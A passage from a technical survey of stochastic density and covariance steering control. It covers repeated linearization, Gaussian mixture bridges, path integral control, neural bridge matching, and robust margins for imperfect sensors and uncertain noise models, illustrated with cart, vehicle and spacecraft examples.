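Suppose the cart's track runs downhill to the right and gets steeper away from zero, so that one time step takes the cart from $x$ to $x + 0.1x^2$ metres. The cart's starting position is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1 m². After one step, the chance that the cart is beyond 2.33 m is 2.6%, because the slope stretches the right tail of the distribution and compresses the left one. A linear approximation around zero drops the squared term, so it leaves the distribution unchanged and gives a chance of 1%. The error shrinks with the spread. If the designer uses the linear approximation to set a margin for a 1% chance, the true chance is 1.8% for a starting standard deviation of 0.5 m and 1.15%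 for 0.1 m.

The mean also moves, from $\mu$ to $\mu + 0.1(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$, which depends on the variance $\sigma^2$. Feedback that changes the spread therefore also changes the average path, so the designer can no longer plan them separately, even without a wall.

### Repeated linearization

Engineers usually plan a path for the nonlinear system first and then design feedback to hold the system near it. The path then takes no account of how well the feedback will work. Ridderhof, Okamoto and Tsiotras (2019), in *Nonlinear Uncertainty Control with Iterative Covariance Steering*, compute both together, starting from a guess and repeating four steps:

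1. Simulate the average path of the nonlinear system under the current commands and gains.
2. At each point on this path, compute the matrices $A_k$ and $B_k$ of the best linear approximation.
3. Solve the convex covariance steering problem with these matrices, including the chance constraints, for a new schedule $v$ and new gains $K$.
4. Stop if the schedule has hardly changed. Otherwise, return to step 1.

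Step 1 can average many random runs or follow a single run without noise. The single run takes less computation but does not capture the shift in the mean described above.

The linear approximation is good only near the path, so the new solution must not stray far from the old one. Since the noise is unbounded, the algorithm can enforce this only with a stated probability:

$$\mathbb P\big(\|x_k - \hat x_k\|_1 \le \Delta_x\big) \ge 1 - p_{\mathrm{tr}}.$$

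Here $\hat x_k$ is the old path, $\Delta_x$ is the permitted distance from it and $p_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the permitted probability of exceeding that distance. If the first guess is poor, the problem may have no solution that both stays close enough to the old path and reaches the target, so the early rounds may replace the constraint on the final mean with a penalty.

The test system was a vehicle moving in a plane, with two position coordinates, two velocities and air drag proportional to the square of its speed. It had to turn round and finish near a given point, with at most a 10% probability of being more than 6 units to either side at each of 25 steps. The algorithm converged in five rounds. In 5,000 simulated runs with the true drag, at most 9.14% of runs were outside the limit at any step. The final position variances were 0.018 and 0.016, well below the permitted 0.1.

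This is encouraging, but the test is not hard because the system is nearly linear. At the starting speed, drag decelerates the vehicle at 0.02, compared with an acceleration of 0.32 in the initial guess for the command.

The 10% limit is guaranteed only for the linearized model, whose state is exactly Gaussian, and only at the 25 steps, not between them. Ridderhof and colleagues say that convergence depends on the problem and give no bound on the error. A designer therefore has to simulate the nonlinear system afterwards, as they did, and increase the margin if too many runs fail.

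### Mixing Gaussian bridges

A single Gaussian cannot represent a distribution with several peaks, but a Gaussian mixture can. Rapakoulias, Pedram and colleagues (2024), in *Go With the Flow*, build a policy for mixtures out of the Gaussian solutions. For every start component $i$ and target component $j$, they compute the least-effort policy $u_{ij}$ that steers one to the other, with density $\rho_{ij}$ along the way. They then choose the share $\lambda_{ij}$ of the probability that should make each journey. The final policy is the average

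$$u(t,x) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(t,x)\,u_{ij}(t,x), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\lambda_{ij}\,\rho_{ij}}{\sum_{k,l}\lambda_{kl}\,\rho_{kl}}.$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is the probability that a cart seen at $x$ is on the journey from $i$ to $j$.

For linear dynamics, this policy reaches the target mixture exactly. Each $\rho_{ij}$ satisfies the Fokker–Planck equation with its own control, and that equation is linear in the density and in the product of control and density. Multiplying each equation by $\lambda_{ij}$ and adding them gives the equation for the mixture, with $u$ as its control. The same argument holds when noise and control enter through different channels.

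The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so the effort is at most $\sum\lambda_{ij}J_{ij}$, where $J_{ij}$ is the effort of each separate journey. Rapakoulias, Pedram and colleagues choose the shares $\lambda_{ij}$ that minimize this bound. This is a linear program because the bound is linear in the shares, which only have to be non-negative and add up to the weights of the start and target components.

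The bound can be loose. In the earlier two-peak example, the cart starts at zero and must finish in peaks 2 m to either side. The bound is 4 m²/s, the effort of driving steadily to one side, but the averaged policy needs only about 2.7 m²/s. That policy is the exact Schrödinger bridge, $u = 2\tanh(2x)$.

The result is worse if the cart's starting position has a variance of 1 m². Both journeys then begin with the same density, so the initial weights are one half everywhere, even for a cart already on the right. For a cart 1.5 m to the right, the averaged policy commands 0.57 m/s to the left, while the exact bridge would move it right. Splitting the starting distribution into several narrower components reduces this wasted control effort, because the linear program can then pair the components on the right with the right-hand peak.

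Chance constraints extend easily to mixtures when the dynamics are linear. The probability that the state is beyond a wall is the weighted sum of the probabilities under each component, so if every component meets a 1% limit, the mixture does too.

In discrete time, averaging the commands no longer works. If the cart has only one step, the average of 2 m right and 2 m left is zero, and the final distribution has a single peak in the middle. In *Schrödinger Bridges and Density Steering Problems for Gaussian Mixtures Models in Discrete-Time*, Rapakoulias, Liu and Tsiotras (2026) draw one of the journeys at every step with probabilities $w_{ij}$ and apply its command. An earlier method by Balci and Bakolas draws a journey once, at the start, and the controller must store it. Both methods produce the same distribution at every step with the same effort. For the discrete-time Schrödinger bridge,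 which minimizes the divergence from a random walk, drawing at every step gives an equal or smaller divergence.

The effort is now exactly $\sum\lambda_{ij}J_{ij}$, so the saving from averaging is lost. With many short steps, the two-peak cart would still need an effort of 4 m²/s with random draws, compared with 2.7 with averaging, so averaging would be better. Rapakoulias, Liu and Tsiotras illustrate the method with two small systems. In one, a single Gaussian in the plane splits into eight in ten steps. In the other, the distribution of a vehicle with two positions and two velocities goes from two components to three in 20 steps.

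### Several linearizations at once

Mixtures can also make linearization more accurate. Mosso, Rapakoulias and colleagues (2026) use them in *Nonlinear Stochastic Density Steering via Gaussian Mixture Schrödinger Bridges and Multiple Linearizations* for distributions so wide that a single linear approximation is poor over much of them. For each pair of components, they compute the least-effort path of the noise-free nonlinear system, linearize around that path and solve a covariance steering problem. They then average the policies as before.

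Suppose the error of a linear approximation is at most $C$ times the squared distance from the point of linearization. The expected error is then at most $C\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ with one linearization and $C\sum_i\alpha_i\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_i$ with one per component, where $\alpha_i$ are the components' weights. The second bound is never larger, because the total variance also includes the distances between the components' means. On the cart's curved track, a starting variance of 1 m² gives an average error of 10 cm. Describing the same distribution with components of variance 0.25 m² reduces the average error to 2.5 cm.

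A smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller error. Mosso and colleagues prove that the error cannot grow when each component of the dynamics is convex or concave everywhere, but gravity does not satisfy this condition. They guarantee that the policy reaches the target exactly if the system follows the blended linear model, but not for the real system.

They tested the method on a simulated flight from Earth's orbit to Mars with two position coordinates and two velocities. One case had three separate start clusters and two target clusters, and the other had a single broad distribution at each end:

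| Case | Linearization | Control effort ($10^{-7}$, scaled units) | Distance from target ($10^{-3}$, scaled units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters | Single | 1.83 | 4.45 |
| Separate clusters | Multiple | 1.65 | 1.25 |
| Broad distributions | Single | 1.95 | 13.6 |
| Broad distributions | Multiple | 1.64 | 12.4 |

The distance is an average of one-dimensional Wasserstein distances over random directions. Using a single linearization took 10.6% more effort in the first case and 18.9% more in the second.

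The large improvement in accuracy for separate clusters is unsurprising, since the single-linearization policy only steers from one overall mean to another and was never designed to produce two clusters. The broad case is a fairer comparison, and there the distance fell by only 8%, to about 40% of the target's standard deviation in position. Using several linearizations clearly saved fuel, but neither policy matched the broad target closely.

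### Path integral control

Path integral control avoids linearizing the dynamics by changing variables in the equation for the optimal cost. Let $V(t,x)$ be the lowest expected cost from state $x$ at time $t$ until the end. For a cart that pays $\tfrac12u^2 + q(x)$ per second and a final cost $g(x)$, it satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation,

$$-\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} = q - \frac12\left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\right)^2 + \frac12\frac{\partial^2V}{\partial x^2}.$$

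The squared term comes from choosing the best command, $u = -\partial V/\partial x$, and makes the equation nonlinear. Now write $V = -\log\varphi$. The second derivative of the logarithm produces a squared term of its own, which exactly cancels the first, and leaves

$$\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial t} = -\frac12\frac{\partial^2\varphi}{\partial x^2} + q\,\varphi, \qquad \varphi(1,x) = e^{-g(x)}.$$

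This equation is linear, and without the running cost $q$ it is the backward equation of the Schrödinger system. The transformation goes back to Wendell Fleming and co-workers, according to *Meshless discretization of LQ-type stochastic control problems* (2013). In *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, Kappen (2005) used the transformation to replace the usual backward computation with forward simulation.

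The step to simulation is the Feynman–Kac formula, which expresses the solution as an average over *uncontrolled* runs that start from $x$ at time $t$:

$$\varphi(t,x) = \mathbb E\left[\exp\left(-\int_t^1 q(x(s))\,ds - g(x(1))\right)\right].$$

To find the command, the controller simulates many runs with noise but no control. It weights each run by $e^{-S}$, where $S$ is the run's state cost, and takes the weighted average of the noise in the first instant. *An optimal control approach to particle filtering* (2021) rightly calls it counter-intuitive that uncontrolled runs can yield the best command.

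The policy can depend strongly on the noise. Suppose the cart must finish at one of two doors, 1 m to either side of zero, and the noise adds 1 m² of variance per second. If the cart is half a metre to the right with two seconds left, the best command is 0.13 m/s back towards the middle, because the noise may still carry it to either side. With 0.2 seconds left, the best command is 2.4 m/s towards the right-hand door. The controller starts to favour the nearer door one second before the end. With a tenth of the noise variance, it would start ten seconds before the end. Kappen calls this symmetry breaking.

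The cancellation requires a quadratic control cost and a fixed relation between that cost and the noise. *Implicit sampling for path integral control, Monte Carlo localization, and SLAM* (2013) describes these conditions as not restrictive. That is fair for a single motor, since a scaling constant can be chosen to satisfy the relation. But with two motors, the one with four times the noise variance must have a quarter of the cost weight, regardless of what the fuel costs. The relation also fails if noise enters where no motor acts.

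Model predictive path integral control, which Grady Williams and colleagues at Georgia Tech developed in the mid-2010s, turns the formula into a controller that replans at every step:

1. Measure the state and shift the previous plan forward by one step.
2. Add random perturbations to many copies of the plan, and simulate each copy with the nonlinear model.
3. Give each run a weight of $e^{-S/\lambda}$, where $S$ is its cost, corrected for sampling around the plan instead of around zero control, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weights favour cheap runs.
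4. Add the weighted average of the perturbations to the plan.
5. Carry out the first command and start again.

The simulations are independent, so a graphics processor can run them in parallel. The method needs no derivatives, and a collision can add a large cost.

*Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) notes that the path integral controller becomes globally optimal as the number of samples approaches infinity. A finite sample may include no trajectory that reaches the goal. For example, if the goal is more than 3 m from an uncontrolled cart, only one run in 740 reaches it within a second, so there is a 26% chance that none of 1,000 samples does. Sampling around the previous plan helps if that plan already leads toward the goal.

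Rare accidents are easy to miss for the same reason, and the algorithm does not limit the probability of a collision. If a plan leads to an accident in one run in a thousand, 1,000 samples will contain no accident 37% of the time, and the controller will then treat the plan as safe.

Path integral control does not normally prescribe a final distribution either. *Path Integral Sampler* (2021) shows that, for a fixed starting point, the optimal policy reaches a chosen distribution $\rho_{\mathrm{target}}$ exactly if the final cost is $g = \log(\rho_{\mathrm{free}}/\rho_{\mathrm{target}})$, where $\rho_{\mathrm{free}}$ is the final density without control. If the starting point is random, finding the right cost requires solving the Schrödinger system.

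### Neural bridge solvers

When only samples of the start and target distributions are available, or the state has thousands of variables, a neural network can represent the policy. Liu, Lipman and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Schrödinger Bridge Matching*, train one to minimize

$$\int_0^1\mathbb E\left[\tfrac12\|u\|^2 + V(x)\right]dt$$

while moving one distribution to the other. Here $V$ is a cost on the state, for example for being inside an obstacle or in a crowd. The method alternates between fitting paths and fitting a drift.

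To fit the paths, the algorithm runs the current policy and records where each run starts and ends. It connects each pair of points with a Gaussian tube, whose centre line and width are smooth curves set by at most 30 control points, with zero width at both ends. The algorithm adjusts the control points to lower the effort and the state cost, so a tube can bend round an obstacle. A formula gives the drift that keeps a particle in its tube, so this step needs no simulation of random paths.

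The network learns by least squares to predict the tubes' drifts from position and time alone. Where several tubes overlap, the best prediction is the weighted average of their drifts, as in the mixture policy but with unlimited components. The improved policy then generates new pairs of start and end points for the next round.

If the network fitted its data perfectly, every round would preserve both end distributions, because each tube starts and ends at points drawn from them. A real network makes errors, and these could accumulate, since each round takes its pairs from the network's own runs. Liu, Lipman and colleagues therefore alternate between training one drift forwards in time and another backwards, so that one end of each pair always comes from the true data. They prove that the objective never rises from round to round if both steps are solved exactly, and that the optimal policy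 is a fixed point. These results do not rule out the method getting stuck at a worse policy.

Their crowd-navigation tests move a population of points across a plane with obstacles, and add a cost for crowding. One comparison is with a method by Koshizuka and Sato that replaces the required end distribution with a penalty:

| Test | Distance from target, penalty method | Distance from target, bridge matching | Objective, penalty method | Objective, bridge matching |
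|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped tunnel | 30.54 | 0.03 | 207 | 461 |
| V-shaped neck | 0.02 | 0.01 | 148 | 156 |
| Several peaks | 67.76 | 4.13 | 4,203 | 229 |

In the tunnel, the penalty method has the lower objective only because it does not take the crowd to its destination. Bridge matching comes very close to the target in two tests, but its distance in the third is 4.13, so the end distribution still needs checking.

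When there is no noise, the points go straight through a narrow gap between obstacles, but when the noise is strong they go around the obstacles entirely. In another test, on a laser scan of Mount Rainier, the method found two separate low-lying routes.

The tests omit much that matters for safety. Unlike a car, the points can move immediately in any direction, and the noise acts in every direction. The obstacle is represented by a smooth penalty, with a weight of 1,500 or 3,000, because training requires its derivative. The method therefore does not limit the probability of a collision.

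Later work has brought matching closer to control. Rapakoulias, Liu and Tsiotras cite a 2025 method by Mei and colleagues that applies flow matching, a closely related training technique, to linear control systems. Mosso and colleagues still consider weak enforcement of the end distribution a common problem in diffusion-based controllers.

### Choosing between them

| Method | Largest test | Main computation | End distribution |
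|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated linearization | 4 state variables | One convex program per round, 5 rounds | Mean and covariance bound, for the linearized model |
| Gaussian mixtures | 4 state variables in the control tests | One Gaussian problem per pair of components, then a linear program | Exact for linear dynamics, approximate otherwise |
| Path integral control | Limited mainly by the number of samples | Many simulations for every command | Not prescribed, except through a special final cost |
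| Bridge matching | 12,288 variables (small colour images) | Training a neural network in advance | Approximate, depends on the network's fit |

The methods have no common benchmark for computing time. The timings for semidefinite programs in the section on exact solutions suggest that the five rounds of the drag example would take under a second and the six covariance problems of the flight to Mars, which could also run in parallel, a few seconds. Bridge matching takes the longest to prepare, but once trained, its network needs only one evaluation per command. In the image test, fitting the tubes took 0.5% of the training time, and training the network and simulating its runs took almost all the rest.

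Repeated linearization is the natural starting point for a vehicle with a few state variables and a stated limit on the probability of a collision, because it handles the limit directly. If the vehicle may pass on either side of an obstacle, a mixture describes the distribution of its state better. Path integral control suits models and costs too irregular to linearize, and bridge matching suits large populations or data with thousands of variables. With either of these last two methods, the designer has to estimate the probability of a collision separately, by simulating the finished policy.

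## Imperfect sensors and wrong models

The guarantees so far assume that the controller receives the exact state and that the designer knows the noise and the dynamics. Errors in any of these change the distribution the controller actually produces, usually without any sign of trouble in the computed plan.

### Steering an estimate

Suppose the cart moves in steps, $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + w_k$, with noise of standard deviation 0.3 m per step. A sensor reports $y_k = x_k + v_k$, where the error $v_k$ has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The *Kalman filter* keeps a running estimate $\hat x$ of the position. Before each reading it adds the latest command to the old estimate, which gives a prediction $\hat x_k^-$. When the reading arrives, it moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

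$$\hat x_k = \hat x_k^- + L_k\,(y_k - \hat x_k^-), \qquad L_k = \frac{P_k^-}{P_k^- + R}.$$

Here $P_k^-$ is the variance of the prediction's error and $R$ is the variance of the sensor's noise, 0.25 m². After a few steps the gain $L_k$ settles at 0.45. The error variance is then 0.20 m² before each reading and 0.11 m² after it.

The true state is the estimate plus its error, $x = \hat x + \tilde x$. In a Kalman filter the two are uncorrelated, because an estimate that helped to predict its own error could be improved. Their covariances therefore add:

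$$\Sigma_x = \Sigma_{\hat x} + \Sigma_{\tilde x}.$$

Control can shrink only the first term. The filter receives the command as an input, so a command shifts the state and the estimate equally and leaves their difference unchanged. The designer can compute $\Sigma_{\tilde x}$ before the run starts, and no controller can achieve a target covariance below it.

The actual minimum variance is slightly higher, because the controller sends its last command before it receives the last reading. For the cart it is 0.20 m², a standard deviation of 0.45 m. The gripper in the earlier hand-over example required 0.30 m or less, so no controller can meet that target with this sensor. With a perfect sensor, only the last disturbance would remain, and a controller could just meet the target.

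Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2023), in *Computationally Efficient Chance Constrained Covariance Control with Output Feedback*, steer the estimate as if it were a fully observed state, treating the filter's corrections as the noise. The semidefinite program for covariance steering then applies, with $\Sigma_f - \Sigma_{\tilde x}$ as the target covariance. The cart itself must avoid the wall, so the safety margins must use the full covariance of the state, not just that of the estimate. The margin contains a square root, which they handle by squaring both sides of the constraint. This leaves a difference of two convex functions, one of which they linearize repeatedly.

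The example is a vehicle with two position coordinates and two velocities. Its probability of crossing either of two lines at any of 20 steps is limited to 2%. The sensors never measure the first position coordinate. Its error variance starts at 0.02 and the target variance is 0.03, so the controller cannot affect at least two thirds of the permitted variance. The program takes 10 ms to solve for 20 steps and 48 ms for 100. An earlier method that stacks all the steps together takes 71 ms and 3.8 s, respectively.

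### When the estimate and its error are correlated

Many sensors measure the state nonlinearly. A camera, for example, gives the direction to another spacecraft but not its distance. The extended Kalman filter, the usual remedy, linearizes the measurement around the current estimate. This can go wrong when the measurement is precise but the prediction is uncertain, because the filter then makes a large correction using a linearization that is accurate only for small ones. Since the Space Shuttle, engineers have responded with *underweighting*, deliberately using a smaller gain than the one computed from the linearized model.

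Qi and Oguri (2026) show in *On Covariance Steering with Nonlinear Measurements* that the sum above does not hold when measurements are underweighted. At the cart's first reading, its position has variance 1 m² and the best gain is 0.8. A gain of 0.6 gives an estimate variance of 0.45 m² and an error variance of 0.25 m². These add up to 0.70 m², but the variance of the cart's position is still 1 m². The missing 0.30 m² is twice the covariance between the estimate and its error, which is zero only for the best gain. The conventional calculation uses 0.70 m², so a margin meant to limit the risk to 1% allows a risk of 2.6%.

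The solution tracks the state and the estimate as one vector of twice the length, so that the covariance between them appears explicitly. The problem stays convex when the policy uses the history of estimates. The filter's gain depends on the estimates that occur in flight, so it differs from the gain assumed in the plan. The controller also corrects for this difference by removing its effect from the estimate before applying the feedback.

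The test simulates a rendezvous in which a spacecraft starts 1.5 km from its target and measures only angles, with an error of 20 arcseconds. At that distance the sensor determines the sideways position to about 15 cm, while the filter's initial uncertainty is 50 m. Over 10,000 runs, conventional steering without underweighting did not meet the required final covariance, and in many runs the spacecraft left the permitted approach cone. Underweighting corrected the filter, but the final covariance was still too large. The joint formulation with the gain correction met the covariance requirement but used slightly more fuel.

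Neither change was enough alone. Without the gain correction, the joint formulation's final distribution differed markedly from the predicted one. The simulated motion was linear, so the test isolates the effect of the sensor. Qi and Oguri expect all such methods to fail in some highly nonlinear cases.

### A margin for noise of unknown shape

The margin of 2.33 standard deviations for a 1% limit assumes a Gaussian state. Suppose instead that the designer knows only that the deviation $X$ from the mean has variance $\sigma^2$. For any $t > 0$ and $c \ge 0$, an outcome with $X \ge t$ also has $(X+c)^2 \ge (t+c)^2$, so by Markov's inequality

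$$\mathbb P(X \ge t) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb E\,(X+c)^2}{(t+c)^2} \;=\; \frac{\sigma^2 + c^2}{(t+c)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $c = \sigma^2/t$, which gives *Cantelli's inequality*,

$$\mathbb P(X \ge t) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + t^2}.$$

Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $t = \sigma\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$, which for a 1% limit is the 9.95 standard deviations mentioned earlier. The bound is exact for a distribution that puts 1% of its probability 9.95 standard deviations out and the rest just on the other side of the mean, so no smaller margin is safe without more information about the distribution.

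The gap widens for stricter limits. A one-in-a-million risk limit requires a margin of 4.75 standard deviations for a Gaussian and 1,000 for an arbitrary distribution. Splitting a 1% limit equally over 20 steps raises the margin for an arbitrary distribution to 44.7 standard deviations, so with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the cart would have to stay more than 22 m from the wall.

*Distributionally Robust Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (Renganathan, Pilipovsky and Tsiotras, 2022) builds this factor into covariance steering. Its *ambiguity set* contains every noise distribution with mean zero and a given covariance. The equations for the mean and covariance do not require Gaussian noise, so only the margin changes and the program stays convex. Iterative risk allocation still works, and it matters more here because small shares of the risk require such large margins.

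The simulation placed a vehicle between two converging lines, with a 10% limit on total risk and noise from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Some runs of the Gaussian plan crossed the lines, while the robust plan stayed within its limit. The paper gives no violation rates, and a few crossings would be consistent with a 10% limit. The comparison therefore shows that the robust plan is more cautious, but it is weaker evidence that the extra caution is needed.

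### Sets built on the Wasserstein distance

Fixing the covariance is a strong assumption in its own right. *Distributionally robust two-stage model predictive control* (2026) objects that such sets require precise estimates of the moments. A *Wasserstein ambiguity set* instead contains every distribution within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a nominal one, so the mean, the spread and the shape may all differ a little from the designer's guess. (From here on, $\varepsilon$ is this radius, and $\gamma$ is the permitted risk.)

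To get a tractable margin, Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Density Control with Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, use the *Gelbrich distance*, which compares only means and covariances and never exceeds the Wasserstein distance. On a line, its square is $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$. The possible pairs $(\mu,\sigma)$ therefore fill a disc of radius $\varepsilon$ around the nominal pair $(\hat\mu,\hat\sigma)$. With $\tau = \sqrt{(1-\gamma)/\gamma}$, the worst pair in the disc gives

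$$\max\,(\mu + \tau\sigma) = \hat\mu + \tau\hat\sigma + \varepsilon\sqrt{1+\tau^2}.$$

For a 1% risk, $\tau$ is 9.95 and the square root is exactly 10, so each centimetre of radius adds 10 cm to the margin. The same margin also limits the worst-case CVaR, so it protects against severe violations without having to be larger.

The Gelbrich distance ignores shape, and this is expensive. A direct calculation for the Wasserstein set starts from the Gaussian CVaR, 1.33 m for the cart. A distribution at distance $\varepsilon$ can raise this average by at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\gamma}$, which uses up the whole distance on moving the worst 1% of outcomes. The table compares the margins at a nominal standard deviation of 0.5 m:

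| Assumption about the cart's position | Margin for a 1% limit |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.16 m |
| Within a Wasserstein distance of 5 cm of that Gaussian | 1.83 m |
| Any single-peaked distribution with that mean and variance | 3.30 m |
| Any distribution with that mean and variance | 4.97 m |
| Any distribution within a Gelbrich distance of 5 cm | 5.47 m |

Knowing something about the shape is clearly worth more than knowing the variance to the last centimetre.

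Pilipovsky and Tsiotras start from an ambiguity set for the noise. In a linear system, this produces an ambiguity set for the state, and the feedback gains determine the set's size and the covariance of the distribution at its centre. The controller must bring this set inside a target set at the deadline. In their first example, a vehicle moving in a plane must stay within 0.2 units of a centreline from step 8 to step 20, with a 5% risk limit on each side at each step. The nominal noise is Gaussian with unit variance, and the ambiguity set for the whole noise sequence has radius 15.

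| Noise in the simulation | Violations, ordinary plan | Violations, robust plan |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 0% | 0% |
| Gaussian, 2.7 times the assumed standard deviation | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Student's t with three degrees of freedom | 3.5% | 0.3% |

The robust plan was much safer under both kinds of unexpected noise, although even the ordinary plan barely exceeded 5%. However, the robust controller also narrowed the final distribution unnecessarily when the noise was as assumed. In a second example, a quadrotor landing in a 20 m/s wind, the robust controller reduced the final horizontal spreads by factors of five and seven, but the quadrotor strayed further on the way down.

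The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. The published formula multiplies the radius by the square of the largest factor by which noise is scaled when it enters the state, but distances scale with the factor itself. At the final step of the first example, that factor is at most 1/30, so the computed set is at least 30 times too small.

No controller could meet the guarantee for a radius of 15. The set includes a distribution that pushes the last disturbance outwards by 40 standard deviations in 14% of runs, since $0.14\times40^2$ is about $15^2$. This moves the vehicle by 0.2 units after the last command, enough to take it over the limit. The simulations therefore provide evidence only about the two kinds of noise tested, not the whole set.

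*Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (Sun, Cescon and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach by computing the extra margin in advance, so that it adds no computation to repeated planning, and proves recursive feasibility for every distribution in the ambiguity set. *DiSKO* (2026) extends the approach to nonlinear systems, imposing worst-case CVaR limits by rewriting the dynamics as linear ones in more variables.

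### Choosing the radius

A guarantee over an ambiguity set is useful only if the set contains the true distribution. Given recorded samples of the noise, statistical bounds give a radius for which the set contains the true distribution with a chosen probability. In *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, Martin and Belgioioso (2026) study how much such a radius increases the control cost compared with a controller designed for the true distribution.

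For one variable, the largest variance within a radius $\rho$ of a nominal standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ is $(\hat\sigma+\rho)^2$, which exceeds the nominal variance by $\rho(2\hat\sigma+\rho)$. At $\hat\sigma = 0.5$ m, a radius of 5 cm allows a variance 21% above nominal. This increase in variance is nearly proportional to $\rho$ when $\rho$ is small and grows with its square when $\rho$ is large. Martin and Belgioioso prove upper bounds of the same form on the excess cost.

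The number of samples is the harder problem. To keep the excess cost below a tolerance $\epsilon$, the bound requires a number of samples proportional to $1/\epsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of random quantities in the run. For the cart with 20 steps and a position sensor, $d$ is 40, so halving the tolerance multiplies the required samples by about a trillion. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the bound gives a sufficient number, not a necessary one. But a designer who cannot collect that many has to pick the radius by judgement and loses the statistical guarantee. The theory also assumes light tails, although the method is meant to protect against heavy ones.

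### Several peaks

When the state's distribution has several peaks, a set centred on a single Gaussian must be large to contain it. If the cart ends in two equally likely, very narrow peaks 2 m either side of zero, the nearest Gaussian is 1.2 m away. At a 1% risk, that radius alone would add 12 m to the margin. *Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization using a Continuous Parameter Space Wasserstein-2 Ambiguity Set* (2026) reports the same effect in an optimization problem, where a set centred on a single Gaussian needed a radius of more than 2.23 units to cover a fitted mixture. Centring the set on the mixture allowed a much smaller radius.

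In *Constrained Multi-Modal Density Control of Linear Systems via Covariance Steering Theory*, Balci and Bakolas (2025) steer one Gaussian mixture to another, but they assume that the noise model is correct. Cantelli's factor extends to their setting. If the mean of every component stays at least 9.95 standard deviations from the wall, each component has at most a 1% risk of crossing it under any independent noise with the assumed mean and covariance, and so does the mixture. Such noise leaves the components' means and covariances unchanged, but the components may no longer be Gaussian.

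### Noise that grows with the command

Errors in the dynamics differ from extra noise because the controller's own actions can make them larger. Suppose the cart's position starts with a variance of 1 m², and the only noise is a random error of 50% in how the motor delivers each command. Commanding a full correction in one step leaves a variance of 0.25 m², all of it from the motor, while commanding an 80% correction leaves 0.20 m². Control theorists call this *multiplicative noise*, and it makes cautious feedback optimal.

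Multiplicative noise ties the spread of the state to its mean. For example, if the error's standard deviation is half the planned move, a 2 m move adds 1 m² of variance. *Covariance Steering of Discrete-Time Markov Jump Linear Systems with Multiplicative Noise* therefore computes the mean and spread together, using the average of the squared state instead of separate means and covariances.

Linear feedback may not be enough to reach an exact target under such noise. In a one-step counterexample, the state has two independent coordinates of variance 1, and the target is a variance of 2 in each with no correlation between them. A command $u$ moves the first coordinate by $u$ and the second by $u$ times a random factor of unit variance. A random command of unit variance reaches the target because it adds 1 to both variances and leaves the coordinates uncorrelated. Linear feedback keeps them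 uncorrelated only if it ignores the second coordinate. Two gains on the first coordinate then bring its variance to 2, but they give the second a variance of 1.17 or 6.83 instead of 2. If the target were only an upper bound, a command of zero would satisfy it, since both variances would stay at 1.

### Systems that jump between modes

In the same paper, the system switches between modes according to a Markov chain, so the next mode depends only on the present one. The modes could be a healthy motor and a weak one. The total covariance is the average covariance within the modes plus the covariance of their means. Two equally likely modes centred 30 cm either side of zero therefore add 0.09 m² of variance, even if the variance within each mode is zero.

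The mixture of modes is not Gaussian, and the paper limits risk with Chebyshev- and Cantelli-type bounds. In one test, these bounds made the first problem infeasible because they depend on reference values that start as poor guesses. The algorithm multiplied the permitted risk of 5% by 32, then halved the multiplier each round and used each solution to improve the reference values. The first round effectively had no risk limits, since it permitted a risk of 160%, but the sixth round met the original limits.

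This method protects against a failure only if the designer has listed the failed mode and knows how often it occurs. It also assumes that the controller observes the current mode at every step. A controller that takes several steps to detect a weak motor will use the wrong gains in the meantime.

### Controllers computed from recorded data

If the designer does not know $A$ and $B$, recordings of the system can replace them. Let the columns of $X_0$ and $U_0$ be recorded states and commands, and let the columns of $X_1$ be the states one step later. Without noise, $X_1 = AX_0 + BU_0$. If the recordings are varied enough, there is a matrix $G$ for any gain $K$ such that $X_0G = I$ and $U_0G = K$. Multiplying the first equation by $G$ gives

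$$X_1G = A + BK,$$

which is all that the covariance equation needs. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2023), in *Data-Driven Covariance Steering Control Design*, used data in this way and matched the model-based solution almost exactly when the data were free of noise.

Noise in the recordings adds an unknown term to $X_1$, and $G$ can amplify it. *Data-Driven Robust Covariance Control for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2023) therefore includes the unknown noise in the optimization. For the cart, suppose a designer estimates the motor's strength from 20 recorded steps with commands of 0.5 m and noise of 0.3 m per step. The 95% interval extends 26% below and above the estimate. If the estimate is correct, a feedback gain of −0.5 holds the variance at 0.12 m², but with the weakest motor in the interval the variance rises to 0.15 m². Guaranteeing 0.12 m² for every motor in the interval requires a gain of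 −0.68, which uses about 50% more effort than a gain of −0.5 if the estimate is correct.

*Data-Driven Covariance Steering with Output Feedback* also allows for noise that is correlated over time. It leaves robustness to estimation errors and non-Gaussian noise, the errors most likely to matter for safety, for future work. For uncertain nonlinear systems, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Covariance Steering* (2025) adds an adaptive controller that certifies a Wasserstein set, and the covariance steering then plans for that set.

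### Events outside the model

Robustness can leave the designer with no solution. If the cart must be centred on zero with a wall 2 m away, a 1% limit with Cantelli's factor requires a standard deviation of at most 0.20 m, but the last disturbance alone contributes 0.30 m. The designer can accept a 2.2% risk, move the wall, or collect evidence about the shape of the noise. The last option seems best if that evidence is available, because it rules out distributions that never occur instead of relaxing the limit.

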